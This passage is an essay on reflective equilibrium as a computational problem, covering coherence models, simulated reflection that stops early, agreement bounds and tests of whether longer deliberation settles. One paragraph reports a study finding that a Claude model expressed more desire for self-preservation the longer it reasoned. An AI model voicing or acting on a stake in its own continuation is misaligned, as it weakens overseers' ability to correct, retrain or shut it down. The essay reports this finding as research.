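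Reflective equilibrium aims for a set of judgments and principles that fit together. Thagard and Verbeurgt formulated this as a computational problem in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1997). A person has to accept or reject each belief in a set. They should accept both or reject both of two beliefs that support each other, and accept exactly one of two beliefs that conflict. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent view is the one that satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight.

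Finding that view is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. With 100 beliefs, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to compare. Thagard and Verbeurgt conclude that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of beliefs, but NP-hardness alone doesn't imply that.

They also describe a fast method that considers the beliefs one at a time and never goes back. Its result depends on the order. Suppose a tree is ill, and fungus and drought are rival explanations. Fungus would explain both the spots on the leaves and the wilting, while drought would explain only the wilting. This gives one conflict and three relations of support, all with equal weight. Let someone accept each belief unless rejecting it would satisfy more constraints:

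- If they start with fungus, they accept it, reject drought, and accept both the spots and the wilting.
- If they start with drought, they accept it, reject fungus, reject the spots and accept the wilting.

Each view satisfies three of the four constraints, so the views are equally coherent by this measure. Thagard and Verbeurgt use an example with the same structure and prefer the explanation that covers more. The score gives that result only if observations get extra weight, so that rejecting the spots lowers it more. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest that people may reason somewhat like this one-pass method because their attention and memory are limited.

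One of the faster approximations is guaranteed to reach, on average, at least 87.8% of the best possible score. But a good score doesn't mean that the beliefs are nearly right. If someone accepts everything they rejected and rejects everything they accepted, the same constraints are satisfied. Two people can therefore both have the best possible score and disagree about every belief, unless some beliefs get special treatment.

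Thagard and Verbeurgt also tried neural networks, which adjust all the beliefs together until nothing changes. Networks with over 400 beliefs and 10,000 constraints settled in fewer than 200 rounds, and larger networks took hardly any longer. In their tests, the networks produced essentially the same views as the method with the guarantee. In general, however, a network may settle in a state that is better than similar states but not the best overall.

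### Reflection that stops too early

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a model small enough to check whether reflection ends in the best state. A simulated person has commitments (the sentences they accept) and a theory of a few principles. Each combination of commitments and theory is a state, and its score is a weighted sum of three things: how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how much the theory implies relative to its number of principles, and how close the commitments stay to the original ones. The person chooses the highest-scoring theory for their current commitments, then the highest-scoring commitments for that theory, and repeats this until neither changes. The process always stops because the number of states is finite and the score never falls.

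One of their runs shows how a person could stop too soon. The person starts with five commitments, none of which implies another. After two steps they have a theory with two principles, and its consequences match their commitments exactly, so they appear to have finished. But a theory with just one of those principles scores higher, so they drop the other at step three and give up the commitment that matched it at step four. Their views stop changing after that.

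With 500 random starting points, 95% of the end points were the best possible state. With 500 random choices of weights, 88% were. The rest fell short because each step improves only the theory or only the commitments, and sometimes both have to change together to reach the best state.

Those runs used a single topic with seven sentences and their negations. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) varied the topic, the weights and the number of sentences. It also tested versions in which a person can change their mind about only one sentence per step, and versions with a linear score in place of the original quadratic one.

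| Revisions allowed at each step | Score | End points that are a best state | Best states that some run reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new theory or commitments | Quadratic | 76% | 49% |
| Any new theory or commitments | Linear | 73% | 33% |
| One sentence | Quadratic | 33% | 27% |
| One sentence | Linear | 45% | 14% |

With one-sentence revisions and the original score, two thirds of the end points are not the best state. The simulated person can't tell that a better state exists, because no single revision would improve their view, and more time wouldn't help since they have already stopped.

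One-sentence revision also did worse as topics grew from six sentences to nine, while the wider search held steady. But the wider search soon becomes impossible, because a person can accept, reject or stay neutral on each sentence. Seven sentences allow 2,187 positions, and 100 allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) mentions a real philosophical application with more than a hundred elements. Questions that large require some kind of local search, and nobody knows how far its success rate falls on them.

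### Different starting points and different orders

In Freivogel's own simulations, an end point counts only if it is a best state and its theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else. Of 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one such end point. In 23% of those cases there were several, because two revisions were equally good and the model chose between them at random. A person could therefore reflect twice from the same starting point and reach different conclusions, neither of which contains a mistake.

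Freivogel then paired people who faced the same topic with different initial commitments. Among 2,444 pairs in which each person had exactly one end point, 27% reached the same one. Reflection brought people closer, as 7% of pairs had compatible commitments at the start, compared with 31% of the pairs of end points. But in every topic he tested fully, each sentence was in one person's final view and its negation was in another's.

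The people in this model consider every sentence at once, so the order of considerations can't affect them. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) instead models people who meet cases one by one, much as philosophers respond to thought experiments. A case is a list of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, and it covers every case within that tolerance of the central case. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the person can ignore the intuition, change the central case or the tolerance, or put the case off until later.

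Suppose each case has four yes-or-no features, and a person's principle covers YYYN and every case that differs from it in at most one feature. They then meet NYYY, which differs in two, and feel sure that the principle should cover it. The smallest repair is to move the principle's centre from YYYN to either YYYY or NYYN. Both repairs fit everything the person has accepted, but the two new principles disagree about six of the 16 cases. If the person chooses by tossing a coin, the toss affects how they later judge those six.

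Baumgaertner and Lassiter found that ten simulated people tended to end up with different principles. They reached a single shared principle only in very limited circumstances, when the researchers gave them many things in common, such as the same intuitions, starting principle and order of cases. The disagreement is partly due to a simplification in the model, which never lets people reopen a case they have judged. This guarantees that everyone finishes, but it also makes early choices permanent.

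### How long it takes to agree

Theorists have derived rates at which people who talk to each other reach agreement. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* considers two perfectly rational people who began with the same probabilities (a common prior) and have since learned different things. To agree on a probability to within ε, they need to exchange only about 1/ε² bits, no matter how much each of them knows. If they may fail with probability δ, *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) gives a bound of about 1/(ε²δ) messages. They would need about 8,000 messages to agree to within five percentage points 95% of the time, if the unknown constant in the bound is one.

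Larger groups have much weaker guarantees. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) extends the analysis to *N* people or AI systems that may start with different priors. Once they have a common prior, they agree after at most about N⁷/(δε)² messages. With the same accuracy and failure rate, the bound is 20 million messages for two participants and 1.6 trillion for ten. At one message a second, 1.6 trillion messages would take about 50,000 years. These are upper limits, so a real group might need far fewer messages.

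The number of messages also leaves out the work of processing each one. Aaronson has a protocol for participants with limited computation, but *Tractable Agreement Protocols* points out that it requires them to calculate and sample from the correct probabilities, given what they have learned. Calculating those probabilities may be the hardest part of the deliberation.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a view is true or stable. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists the question of when the agreed estimate is approximately correct as open.

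### Longer reasoning in models and people

Experiments on language models show that more reasoning can make answers better or worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that as models reasoned for longer, they stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks but became less accurate on some tasks designed to expose failures. For example, irrelevant details in a simple counting question increasingly distracted Claude models. The paper counted a change in accuracy as a trend only if it exceeded two percentage points and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

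They also gave the models 15 safety-related tasks, several of them about a model's own preferences. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more desire for self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. This shift could be either correction or drift, and it matters more than an arithmetic error for a scheme that relies on what a reasoner would want after reflection. The models date from 2025, so these failures may not apply to current ones. But a developer who had tested them only on ordinary arithmetic would have wrongly concluded that extra reasoning was harmless.

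Training can change whether longer reasoning helps or hurts accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. Longer reasoning sharply reduced an untrained model's accuracy and did not clearly benefit a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. When training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. With an added penalty for overthinking, accuracy peaked at 77.1% after only 35–40 tokens, or roughly 30 words. The best length for one version of a model may be wrong for the next, so developers need to repeat the test after each round of training.

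The closest experiments with people are deliberative polls. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In September 2019, the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States fell from about 79% to 40%, so their initial opinions on this issue were a poor guide to what they thought after deliberating.

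A year later, the participants still differed from a control group in how they voted. This shows that a weekend of deliberation can have lasting effects, but not that a second weekend would have left their opinions unchanged. During that year, they mostly encountered politics in ordinary life, without briefings or moderated discussion. To test whether their opinions had settled, the organisers would have had to bring some of them back for more deliberation and measure how much their opinions changed.

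### Doubling the budget

A developer can run such a test on an AI system, or on people if the budget allows:

1. Choose what to measure and how much further movement is acceptable before seeing any results.
2. Run the deliberation for one hour, then from scratch for two, four, eight and 16 hours, and record how much the answer changes with each doubling.
3. Repeat the runs with the considerations in a different order and with different starting views.
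4. Use the short runs to predict the results of a few much longer ones, and only then carry out the long runs.

Doubling the length of a deliberation makes slow drift visible. If the steps shrink as 1/*t*, each doubling moves the answer by the same amount, however small the individual steps have become. The invented example below gives the probability, in per cent, that a deliberator assigns to each of three claims.

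| Hours | Claim A | Claim B | Claim C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 58 | 54 | 58 |
| 4 | 62 | 58 | 62 |
| 8 | 64 | 62 | 64 |
| 16 | 65 | 66 | 65 |
| 64 | 66 | 74 | 30 |

For claim A, each change is half the one before, so after 16 hours we expect about one more point of movement. Claim B moves four points with every doubling of the time, so it moves another eight points between hours 16 and 64. It moves less than half a point in the sixteenth hour, so someone watching hour by hour might think it had nearly settled. Claim C looks the same as claim A for 16 hours, but then the deliberator finds an argument that reverses the answer, which only a longer run can reveal.

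But a few long runs can't rule out reversals. If ten long runs on different questions contain none, the true reversal rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 runs without a reversal, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. At 64 hours each, 59 runs take 3,776 hours, which is feasible for many AI systems but is almost two years of full-time work for a person. The questions should also resemble the ones that matter and include some the developer has designed to make long reasoning go wrong.

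Shuffling has similar limits. Ten considerations can come in 3.6 million orders. If 20 random orders all lead to the same answer, up to 14% of the remaining orders could still lead to a different one (at 95% confidence). If the answers differ, a longer run may not make them agree, because early choices can be permanent. The developer could let the deliberator reopen earlier judgments and then test again. If the order still matters, the developer should report the range of answers, because choosing a single order would determine the conclusion.

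Several things can make a deliberation look finished when it isn't:

- The deliberator has tried only small revisions. Suggesting larger ones, or restarting from an opposing view, can show whether a better position exists.
- Several deliberators agree, but they are copies of one model or have seen each other's answers. The panels of AI judges described earlier became almost unanimous without becoming more accurate.
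- The answer has stopped moving because nothing new is coming in. A model that keeps repeating its earlier reasoning will give the same answer every time, so the developer should check whether the last few hours produced any new considerations.
- The changes are small but don't shrink from one doubling to the next.

Even a deliberation that passes has been tested only up to the length of the longest run. If answers are stable between 16 and 64 hours, that is reasonable evidence that they would hold at 128 hours, but very little evidence that they would hold after a thousand years. Ana has a month to decide about the spray, so she can't do a long run on her own question. She could look for similar decisions that people went on studying for years, and count how often they kept the view they held after a month.
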